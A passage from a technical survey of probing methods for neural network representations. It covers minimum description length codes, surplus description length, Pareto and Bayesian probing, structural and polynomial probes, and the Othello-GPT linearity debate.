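Barenholtz found that Llama-2-7B's activations contained location information beyond the country, even though the model scored below a demanding country baseline. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B's 0.88. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function of the country could predict, a probe on the remainder still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The probe's overall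 R² was at most 0.01 because differences within countries account for only a few percent of the variance in the coordinates.

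## Charging for the probe's complexity and data

Researchers can allow probes of any size and keep strong ones from distorting a measurement by penalizing each probe for how hard it is to learn. Cross-entropy already measures a probe's errors in bits, so adding a penalty that is also in bits gives a single score.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) account for the probe's complexity and data by treating probing as a communication problem. Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. If they both have a probe, the label y for representation r takes log₂(1/q(y | r)) bits, where q(y | r) is the probability the probe assigns to y given r. But Bob doesn't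 start with the trained probe, so the message has to convey both the probe and the labels. The total length of the message is called the codelength.

### The online code

The online code conveys the probe without sending any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure, and divide the N examples into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block at log₂ K bits each.
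3. Both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, and they return to step 3 until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S = N, and qᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, then

L_online = t₁ log₂ K + Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂(1/qᵢ(yⱼ | rⱼ))

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and j runs over the examples in block i + 1. Each probe encodes only labels that were not in its training data, so memorising past labels does not shorten the code unless it helps with new ones.

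Suppose there are 1,000 binary labels and two representations, A and B. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode with either representation. The table gives the number of bits needed for the remaining labels.

| Labels | Bits per label, A | Total, A | Bits per label, B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Next 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.8 | 320 |
| Last 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
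| All 1,000 | | 320 | | 520 |

A researcher who compared only the final probes would call the representations equal. The codelengths differ by 200 bits because a probe on A learns most of the task from 100 examples, while a probe on B needs 500. The online codelength is the area under the learning curve, which plots loss against the number of training examples. Zhang and Bowman compared networks at a single point on such a curve, using 1% of the labels.

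### The variational code

Alice can also send the weights explicitly. Sending each one to many decimal places would be wasteful, so in the variational code she and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and she in effect sends a narrower distribution β:

L_var = D(β‖α) + the average over weights drawn from β of Σᵢ log₂(1/q(yᵢ | rᵢ))

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels given the probe. If the prior spreads a weight evenly over some range, narrowing it to half the range takes 1 bit and narrowing it to 1/1,024 of the range takes 10 bits. A weight that stays as uncertain as the prior takes no bits. Training minimises the total, so it makes a weight precise only when that saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe. Voita and Titov used a version that also removes unneeded units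 from the probe.

### Real and control tasks

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which each word has a fixed random label. They probed ELMo with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second, with codelengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code | Variational code |
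|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took 75% more bits to send with the online code. The variational code shows that this is because the random labels needed a larger probe. On the first layer, training kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had found a small probe by trying several sizes, whereas the variational method sets the size during training.

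Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the embedding layer, the control task had higher accuracy in eight settings but a longer codelength in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers, but not their codelength ranking.

They describe codelength as stable across settings, which is true of the real task. On the first layer, the online codelength stayed between 87,000 and 96,000 bits for the real task but ranged from 477,000 to 790,000 bits for the control task, so the gap between the tasks still depended heavily on the probe. All ten settings were MLPs of the same kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether a linear probe would rank the layers the same way.

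Codelength also doesn't establish which ELMo layer better represents parts of speech, because it reflects how hard a rule is to learn but not which features the rule uses. The first layer has the shorter code for the real task, but also for the control task, so its advantage could still come from word identity.

Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights above them. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, while the online codelengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The online and variational codes mostly agreed across seven tasks. One exception was coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), where the trained second layer had a shorter online code than the random one (55,000 bits against 65,000) but a longer variational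 code (56,800 against 54,300).

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies both online codelength and control tasks to Chronos, a model for forecasting time series. The paper updates one probe continually, replaying older examples, instead of training a new probe for each block. According to the paper, a selective probe should compress the control labels no better than a uniform code. That is reasonable for labels without any repetition, but Hewitt and Liang give a word the same control label every time it appears, and on ELMo's first layer the online code compressed those labels about tenfold.

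### Separating the probe from the labels

The online code has no separate term for the probe, so Voita and Titov estimate the probe's share of the codelength by subtracting the final probe's cross-entropy on all the data from the online codelength. If the final probe's cross-entropy in the worked example is 0.2 bits per label, or 200 bits for all 1,000 labels, the estimates are 320 − 200 = 120 bits for A and 520 − 200 = 320 bits for B.

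The subtraction is intuitive, but every bit of the online code encodes a label and none encodes a weight. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, worked out when it can count as the cost of a model. They consider how much the trained weights would vary if the inputs stayed fixed and the labels came from the true distribution again. With deterministic training, they prove that

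average gap ≥ entropy of the trained weights given the inputs + average divergence of the online predictions from the truth

The gap is therefore an upper bound on the description length of the weights, and it also includes the extra code length from poor predictions during training.

The proof assumes that the final model gives the training labels at least as much probability as someone could who knew only the inputs, the trained weights and how training works. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold for models that fit their training data almost perfectly without memorising it. It fails for models that underfit and for models that memorise so strongly that their weights nearly determine the labels. In their tests on image classifiers, the gap correlated at above 0.9 with the difference between training and test performance, but they could not check the assumption directly. Many linear probes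 underfit, and control tasks require memorisation, so the theorem may not cover some of the most important comparisons in probing.

A related measure subtracts the loss on new data instead. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define

excess description length = online codelength − N × the final model's test loss per label

They developed excess description length to study whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. If every example has its own random label, a model may memorise the training set and reach zero training loss. The earlier subtraction would then assign the whole codelength to the model. But the model's test loss stays at log₂ K or above, so the excess description length is about zero in expectation under sensible training. Hewitt and Liang's control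 labels would give a positive value because they recur in the test data.

### Surplus description length

Codelength depends on the number of labels as well as on the representation. Suppose that after the first 1,000 labels in the worked example, A's code keeps growing by 0.2 bits per label, while the growth of B's code falls to 0.1 bits per label. After another 2,000 labels, both codes are 720 bits long, and B's code is shorter from then on.

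Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found the same kind of reversal on real data. They propose fixing the quality of the probe instead of the size of the dataset. Write L(n) for the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on n examples, and choose a loss ε that counts as solving the task. Then

surplus description length = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

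ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

The surplus description length is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at ε. With ε at 0.2 bits, it is 100 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.1 = 120 bits for A and 100 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.6 = 320 bits for B. Further labels add nothing once the loss stays at or below 0.2. Both representations have a sample complexity of 500 at this ε, so sample complexity doesn't reflect B's slower progress. With ε at 0.3, the sample complexity is 100 for A and 500 for B.

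Whitney and colleagues tested the measures on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo. The last column gives the number of labels a probe needed to reach a loss of 0.1.

| ELMo layer | Codelength, 461 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 885 | 92,403 | more than 474,838 |
| First | 1,009 | 52,649 | 237,967 |
| Second | 1,018 | 65,469 | 474,838 |

The embeddings had the shortest code with 461 labels but by far the longest with the full dataset. No layer reached the target loss with 461 labels, so the new measures gave only lower bounds. A researcher would then know that the data were insufficient, whereas codelength always produces a ranking.

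The choice of ε can also change the ranking, though. In the extended example, A has the smaller surplus at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.1 its surplus is infinite because its loss never falls that far. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε. They also acknowledge that both measures depend on the probe's architecture and training procedure. Both measures improve on codelength by requiring the researcher to say how good a probe must be, instead of leaving that to the size of a dataset.

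### Accuracy and complexity as two axes

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity, rather than combining the two into one score. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises the representation.

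Their complexity measures for a linear probe with matrix W include the rank of W and its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For an MLP, they shuffle the labels among the training examples and measure how accurately the probe can learn them. Unlike a control task, this gives separate occurrences of a word unrelated labels. They score the probe on its training data because they want to measure memorisation.

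When the nuclear norm was the measure of complexity, one-hot codes and fastText vectors were more accurate than BERT at every level for part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. One-hot codes do well with simple probes because they identify each word directly, and giving each word its usual tag is already 83% to 87% accurate in these languages. But the researchers trained the one-hot vectors together with the probe, and their formula penalises only the matrix W, so some of what the one-hot probes learned may not have counted as complexity.

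Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues call the result nonsensical if it means that one-hot codes contain more syntax than BERT. Choosing only for simplicity favours word identity, while choosing only for accuracy leads back to the theorem that BERT has no more information than the sentence. The researchers blame the task, so they tried full dependency parsing, in which a probe scores possible parents for each word and they use the scores to recover a tree for the whole sentence. The table gives hypervolumes, with shuffled-label memorisation as the measure of complexity.

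| Language | One-hot | Random vector per word | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT had the largest hypervolume in every language except Marathi. The frontier shows the complexity at which each representation does best, but the result still depends on how complexity is measured.

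### Bayesian model evidence

A Bayesian approach averages over all the probes in a family instead of charging for one. Let P stand for a choice of architecture and a prior over its weights. The evidence is the probability that this prior gives to the observed labels:

p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, weights) p(weights | P) d(weights)

A family that is too simple contains no probe that gives the labels a high probability. A very flexible family contains some, but also many that predict other labels, so the average probability its probes give the labels can also be low. The evidence therefore penalises unnecessary complexity without a separate term for it.

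The evidence also gives a codelength. Suppose an observer starts out considering every rate of positives equally likely, then sees three positive labels in a row. The observer gives the first label a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3 and the third 3/4. Their product, 1/4, is the evidence, and an online code that uses these updated probabilities has length log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The variational code is longer by the divergence of β from the observer's exact beliefs after seeing the data. An online code with an ordinary probe only approximates the evidence's codelength, since training picks a single setting of the weights instead of averaging over settings.

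In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) use the evidence to measure how well a representation suits a task. For each representation, they search over linear probes and MLPs with different amounts of weight decay, and score the representation by the highest evidence they find. Two representations can therefore be scored with different probes, whereas earlier studies usually used the same probe for both.

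Random vectors did not have more evidence than pretrained representations in any of the 28 tasks. This is a fairly easy test because each example got a new random vector, so the vectors didn't identify the word. An untrained network or a fixed random vector per word would be a harder test. fastText did better than BERT at predicting tense, and better on all the word-level tasks in Turkish, where its use of word fragments may help with long inflected words. BERT did better on dependency labels in every language.

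The best probes for words and pairs of words usually had at least one hidden layer, except on random vectors, where a linear probe was enough to predict the most common label. But even linear probes could be too complex. On German part-of-speech tagging with BERT, weak weight decay created a gap between training and test loss and reduced the evidence. When Immer and colleagues gave each weight of a linear probe its own regularisation strength, the search pushed many weights to nearly zero.

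The score also leaves out the bits needed to tell Bob which P Alice chose. A complete code would include them, because choosing the best P after seeing the labels is a kind of fitting. Identifying one of eight equally likely options takes 3 bits, which hardly matters for thousands of labels, but the number could be much larger if every weight had its own regularisation strength.

### Bayesian mutual information

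Pimentel and Cotterell also start from an agent with a prior, but they measure its predictions after it has seen N labelled examples:

I_N(R → Y) = H_N(Y) − H_N(Y | R)

The first term is the agent's cross-entropy using label frequencies alone, and the second is its cross-entropy using the representation. The value can be negative. As N grows, it converges to mutual information if the agent's beliefs include the truth, and to V-information otherwise.

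Bayesian mutual information measures how many bits the representation would save on the next label after a given number of examples, and codelength reflects the total saving. In the worked example, the labels are balanced and take 1 bit each to encode without a representation. A's Bayesian mutual information is 0 bits at the start, 0.7 after 100 examples and 0.8 after 500. Adding it up over the labels gives 400 × 0.7 + 500 × 0.8 = 680 bits, which is exactly what A's code saves compared with 1,000 bits.

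Pimentel and Cotterell measured learning curves for four languages, with 50 training sets ranging from one example to a whole corpus. The agents used linear probes or MLPs with a broad prior on the weights, so the representation initially gave them no information. On English dependency labels, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) all gave negative information when data were scarce, meaning that a probe on one of these representations predicted worse than one that ignored it and used only label frequencies. fastText vectors gave positive information even then.

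They explain that high-dimensional vectors and a weak prior make it easy to overfit a few examples. Their approximation may have contributed, because the agents used only the most probable setting of the weights. A full Bayesian agent would average over all the settings that were still plausible, which usually makes predictions less confident.

With more data, the order changed. On English part-of-speech tagging, information was easiest to extract from ALBERT, while in the other three languages multilingual BERT and fastText were about equal. Pimentel and Cotterell use these curves to dispute *Pareto Probing*'s conclusion that part-of-speech tagging is too easy for probing. Even this task is hard with few labels, so a measure that accounts for the amount of data can still distinguish the representations. The dependency curves were still changing at the largest training sets, so their limits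 remain unclear.

### What happens as data grow

The measures behave differently as the number of labels, N, grows without limit.

| Measure | Behaviour as N grows |
|---|---|
| Codelength | grows in proportion to N, unless the loss falls to zero |
| Surplus description length, ε equal to the lowest achievable loss | usually keeps growing, but slowly |
| Surplus description length, ε above that loss | settles at a finite value |
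| Bayesian mutual information | converges to mutual information or V-information |

Codelength is the negative logarithm of the Bayesian evidence, so the two behave alike. The shuffled-label measure in *Pareto Probing* would shrink for any fixed probe as the dataset grows, because a probe of limited size cannot memorise an unlimited number of random labels.

Pimentel and Cotterell show that surplus description length is generally unbounded when ε is the true conditional entropy and the weights can vary continuously, because the agent can keep learning their values more precisely. Whitney and colleagues describe it as bounded for that ε. In a well-behaved family with d weights that contains the true distribution, the surplus after N labels is roughly (d/2) log₂ N bits. With ten weights, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 labels adds about 50 bits. Any ε above the minimum loss keeps the surplus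 bounded, since the loss eventually drops below ε.

Pimentel and Cotterell prefer Bayesian mutual information because it doesn't diverge. But once it converges, it no longer shows what they set out to measure, which is how easily probes can extract a property. In the original worked example, both representations reach 0.8 bits after 500 examples and have the same value from then on. Their codelengths keep growing, but the difference between them stays at 200 bits as long as the losses stay equal. Comparing ease of extraction therefore requires the whole curve of Bayesian mutual information or a difference between codelengths.

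### Priors, codes and the choice of family

All of these methods replace the choice of a probe family with the choice of a prior, a training procedure, a measure of complexity or a target loss. *Pareto Probing* objects that description length always lets a researcher "hack" the prior to favour some probes over others. In the example of three positive labels, an observer who was certain from the start that 90% of labels are positive would need only 0.46 bits instead of 2, but would need about 10 bits if all three labels were negative.

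*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function in a two-part code as the length of the shortest hypothesis that produces it, and the code's prior sets the length of every hypothesis. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, so changing the code cannot give every function a short description. In the same framework, an ordinary family of functions is the special case where every function outside the family has infinite length.

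A code does move the choice of probe family into the choice of prior, but giving a useful family a low prior adds only a fixed number of bits, whereas excluding it adds bits with every label. In the earlier example of the XOR of two bits, a family containing only probes that are linear in those bits needs 1 bit for every label, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 labels. If the prior also gives a probability of 1/1,024 to probes that can use the product of the bits, relying on them adds at most 10 bits, plus the bits needed to learn their weights.

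The 10 bits hardly matter with 1,000 labels, but with 20 labels they are half the length of a uniform code. The prior therefore has the most influence when data are scarce, which is also when measures of ease of extraction differ most. Two researchers with different priors could agree about which representation is better on a large dataset and disagree on a small one.

For the online code, the prior is implicit in the architecture, initial weights and training procedure. Donoway and colleagues note that a high learning rate can lengthen the code by worsening the early predictions, yet still lead to a lower test loss. They recommend holding the procedure fixed when comparing results. This makes the comparison consistent, but the procedure may still suit one representation better than another.

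Like selectivity, codelength can't detect knowledge built into the probe from the start. A probe that recovers the sentence and runs a trained tagger on it would give about as short a code for an untrained network as for BERT, if both preserved the sentence.

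## Which family of probes to choose

Codes and priors make the choice of probe family matter less, but researchers still need a reason to prefer one family to another. The usual reason is simplicity, but *Pareto Probing* showed that a probe's simplicity depends on how it is measured. Researchers have therefore also based the choice on the purpose of the study, a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, or symmetries of the representation.

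### Matching the probe to the purpose

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the goal of a study should determine which probe to use. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers have long trained similar models on brain activity. Neuroscientists distinguish decoders, which predict a property from activations, from encoders, which predict activations from a property. Nearly all probes of language models are decoders.

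| Goal | Direction | Limits on the probe family |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the activations can predict a property at all | Decoder | None |
| Compare two sets of properties as accounts of the activations | Preferably encoder | None required |
| Find activations to alter in an experiment | Either | None required |
| Find out whether later parts of the network could easily use a property | Decoder | Should imitate how those parts read the activations |
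| Discover the form in which a network represents a property | Either | The family is the hypothesis |

An encoder suits the second goal because two sets of properties can be equally easy to decode even though one explains far more of a layer's activations. If phonetic properties predict the activations better than syntactic properties do, the layer is closer to a phonetic processor than a syntactic one. But when one set of properties determines the other, an encoder with unlimited expressivity cannot distinguish them.

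The table helps explain why Pimentel and colleagues and Hewitt and Liang preferred different probes, but it is less useful for finding out what later layers can use. Neuroscientists often choose linear decoders for this purpose because they assume that a downstream region reads its input linearly. Ivanova and colleagues point out that neurons also compute nonlinearly and that most transformations between a network's layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe can understate what is usable. The network's own later components would be a more faithful family of probes.

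### The structural probe

If the probe family is a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, it can be quite specific. In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" stands next to "was", but four grammatical links separate them in the parse tree. Only one link separates "chef" from "was". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed that networks encode these tree distances as distances between word vectors. Their structural probe learns a matrix B, the same for every sentence, and predicts the number of links between words i and j as

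‖B(rᵢ − rⱼ)‖²

Training minimises the absolute difference between this prediction and the true number. To recover a tree, the researchers then find the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance.

The distances are squared because ordinary distances cannot represent most trees. Suppose a word has three neighbours, each one link from it and two links from each other. The word would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of neighbours, which is impossible if all three are in different places. With squared distances, we can give each link its own perpendicular direction and a length of 1, and place each word by adding up the links on its path from the root. The difference between two word vectors then consists of the links between them, and by Pythagoras its squared length is the number of links. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains this method and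 reports that squared distances also worked considerably better in practice.

Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for baselines such as ELMo's embedding layer. The failure on the baselines shows that the probe could not produce the trees from word identity alone.

Other families express other hypotheses. The structural probe uses squared distance, which is the same in both directions, so it needs a second measurement, each word's depth in the tree, to show which of two words depends on the other. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) proposes a polar probe that also uses the direction between two word vectors to recover the type and direction of each link. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies both probes to later models. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) replaces the linear transformation with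 a nonlinear one. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses the original version, training one probe for every layer with a matrix that maps each word vector to 64 dimensions.

However well one of these probes scores, another form of encoding may fit the same vectors about equally well.

### Affine symmetry and polynomial probes

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive a probe family from a general principle. Two networks can compute the same outputs while using different coordinates for their representations. If a probe family finds a property in one set of coordinates but misses it in the other, its result depends on the choice of coordinates. Lee and Kondor therefore require the family to be stable, meaning that it can compute the same scores in both sets of coordinates.

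Their argument starts at the last layer, where a matrix U turns the representation r(x) of an input x into one score for every possible output. Suppose a second network has a representation r′(x) and a matrix U′, and that both networks give the same scores:

U′r′(x) = U r(x) for every input x

Suppose also that both representations have d dimensions, that the vectors r(x) span all d of them, and that both matrices have rank d. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix G with

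r′(x) = G r(x) and U′ = U G⁻¹

The proof uses a matrix P for which PU′ is the identity, which exists because U′ has rank d. Multiplying both sides of the first equation by P gives r′(x) = PU r(x), so G = PU. Substituting this back gives U′G r(x) = U r(x) for every input x. The vectors r(x) span the whole space, so U′G = U, and G must be invertible because U has rank d.

If the last layer also adds a bias to each score, the two representations can differ by a constant vector as well, so they are related by an affine map, r′(x) = G r(x) + b. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal scores imply nearly linearly related representations. Its bound is weak if U′ maps some directions nearly to zero.

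The next step is to find the probe families that are stable under every invertible affine map. Lee and Kondor consider spaces of continuous functions that each return a single score, and they add a requirement of shallowness: the space must be linear and finite-dimensional, so that every function in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that apart from the space containing only zero, the only such spaces are

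all polynomials in the coordinates of r of degree at most ℓ, for some ℓ

Linear probes with a bias term are the case ℓ = 1, and ℓ = 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

The one-dimensional case shows why. If a stable space contains x³, it must also contain the shifted function (x + 1)³, and therefore the difference 3x² + 3x + 1. Repeating the step gives a linear function and then a constant, so the space contains every polynomial up to degree 3. If a stable space contains max(0, x), a common nonlinearity in neural networks, it must also contain max(0, x − t) for every t. Each of these functions bends at a different point, so none is a weighted sum of the others, and the space cannot be finite-dimensional. The exponential function also fails, because rescaling x gives e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, which are all linearly independent.

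Probes limited to a few coordinates fail the stability test, because a change of coordinates spreads the same function over many coordinates. In a simulation, Lee and Kondor fitted a full quadratic probe and one restricted to 50 products of coordinates. After a change of coordinates, they could rewrite the full probe to give the same scores to within rounding error. The restricted probe had to keep the same 50 products, and its R² fell to −18.3.

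### What the symmetry argument leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine ℓ, so we can't use it to choose between linear and quadratic probes. For a representation with 4,096 dimensions, a linear score has 4,097 coefficients and a full quadratic one has about 8.4 million. Lee and Kondor therefore mostly use a smaller quadratic probe, which they call CP rank-1. It multiplies two linear functions of r and adds a third.

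This smaller family is stable, but it isn't a linear space, since the sum of two such products is generally not a single product. It therefore meets the symmetry requirement but not the theorem's definition of shallowness. The same is true of MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units, which are stable because an affine change of coordinates only changes the weights and biases of their first layer. The requirement of a finite-dimensional linear space excludes MLPs, so a researcher who drops it for CP rank-1 probes needs another reason to exclude MLPs. Symmetry also doesn't justify every linear probe in practice, since weight decay hampers a probe more in some coordinates than in others.

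The larger gap is that the proof covers only the last layer, while researchers do most of their probing on earlier ones. The proof works because a linear map turns the last representation directly into scores. Nothing comparable constrains a middle layer, since many nonlinear layers follow it. Two networks could produce identical outputs even if one did most of its computation in its first half and the other in its second half. Their middle layers might then be related only in a very complicated way.

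Requiring stability under every continuous invertible change of coordinates would leave only constant functions. For example, cubing every coordinate turns a linear function into a polynomial of degree 3. For two networks with the same architecture, though, the symmetry can be narrower than the affine one. In a layer of units that output max(0, x), we can reorder the units or rescale them by positive factors and compensate in the next layer, but we generally can't rotate them. A probe that uses only a few units would then be a reasonable choice. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have "weaker, richer, or only approximate" symmetries, which could permit other probe families.

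Some evidence suggests that trained networks are approximately linearly related anyway. Lee and Kondor trained probes for toxicity, jailbreaking and three other properties on Qwen-2.5-7B, then transferred them to Mistral-7B using a linear map fitted between the two models' activations on unlabelled text. The transferred probes had AUCs from 0.67 to 0.97. On a randomly initialised network, AUCs were near chance for four of the five properties. This supports using linear maps between these two models for the directions that the probes read, but the linear relationship is an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the theorem.

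### Degree-2 probes on an agreement task

In their main test on language models, Lee and Kondor used three Pythia models to predict whether a verb agrees in number with a subject. They first trained 30 linear probes on individual words and applied each one to both the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then trained three more probes on those scores. The table gives the AUCs.

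| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | CP rank-1 | Gain of CP rank-1 over linear (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The gains are large and consistent, but the researchers chose the task because it has degree 2. Two words agree when both are singular or both are plural, so the label depends on the product of two number features, much like the XOR of two bits. The full quadratic probe did worse than CP rank-1 because it overfitted.

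The experiment shows that a quadratic probe is good at combining features that linear probes have already extracted. Probes on the original activations, without the 30 linear probes in between, scored 20 to 32 points below CP rank-1. The experiment isn't evidence that the network represents agreement in a quadratic form, because the network never processed the subject and verb together and so couldn't compute whether they agreed. The two words came from different sentences, so that the probe couldn't use signs that they came from the same one. The network's vectors provided whether each word was singular or plural, and the quadratic probe compared them.

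### Does the architecture make features linear?

A more direct argument for linear probes is that a transformer itself reads its representations linearly. Attention heads pass information between positions through matrices, and another matrix turns the final representation into scores for the next token. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) concludes that features must occupy linear subspaces that stay the same across contexts.

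Their theorem covers what they call communicable features. By definition, these have the same value in at least two contexts, and a linear readout can recover that value. The theorem therefore shows that linearly readable features have a linear form, which is close to its assumption. It doesn't show that every feature a transformer uses is communicable. For example, a matrix can carry two bits forward unchanged and a later MLP layer can compute their XOR, even though no linear readout could recover the XOR before that layer.

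Some of their evidence does suggest that linear directions are common. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared the vector for a word such as "France" with those for indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The word's vector was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads across four datasets.

In another experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its final matrix, a linear readout, with an MLP. The MLP gave the right answer about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same vectors did so only about 20% of the time. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. They take these results as support for their theory, since removing the linear readout removed the pressure towards a linear form. But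 the middle layers of an ordinary transformer also feed into MLPs, so the experiment also suggests that a middle layer could hold usable information that a linear probe largely misses.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute about whether a representation is linear concerns the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from only the sequence of previous moves, and its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. When they removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%, so memorisation could not explain its performance.

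They then probed each layer to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rates across layers, in percent.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Li and colleagues had good reasons for concluding that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form. The MLP did hardly better than the linear probe on the random network, so the MLP couldn't simply compute the board from the moves. They also changed the activations until the MLP's output was a different board, and the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the new board.

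In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a simpler explanation. He noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. The network predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move matters more than whether it is black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed for this property and compared the results, which are given here in percent at the best layer.

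| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Two-layer MLP | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

To see why the labels matter so much, let s be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

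colour = s × t

This is the XOR problem again. If the network represents s and t linearly, an MLP probe can multiply them but a linear probe can't. Nanda suspects the original MLP probe did this. He also found that a linear probe trained only on one colour's moves was almost perfect, and worked reasonably well on the other colour's moves if he reversed its output.

The control with random weights could not have revealed the problem. It showed that the probe wasn't computing the whole board from the moves, but a random network hasn't computed s, so the MLP had nothing useful to multiply by t. A probe that does one small step of the computation itself can still pass this kind of control.

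Part of the linear probe's score for black and white also came from simpler information. Garg computed a floor of 0.80 accuracy using only which player placed each disc, ignoring flips. His linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, below the floor, while a nonlinear probe recovered 45% of the headroom. For "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. Disc placement alone can't explain that result, so the trained network must have accounted for flips.

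Intervention experiments also support the relative labels. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations to flip a disc, then counted wrong predictions about which moves were legal on the new board. The average was 2.72 errors without an intervention and 0.10 with the vector added, slightly below the 0.12 for the original, more complicated method.

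Later work extended the finding to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear probe works even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar board features.

Changing the label can therefore change which probe family is sufficient. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "black" into "mine" or "yours" and back. The linear probe could distinguish the two accounts only because, unlike an unlimited probe, it cannot do this conversion itself. But its failure on black and white was evidence only against a linear code for those labels, and finding the better labels required guessing that the network encodes the board relative to the player whose turn it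 is. According to Nanda, before the result was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the MLP was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, expected a truly nonlinear one.
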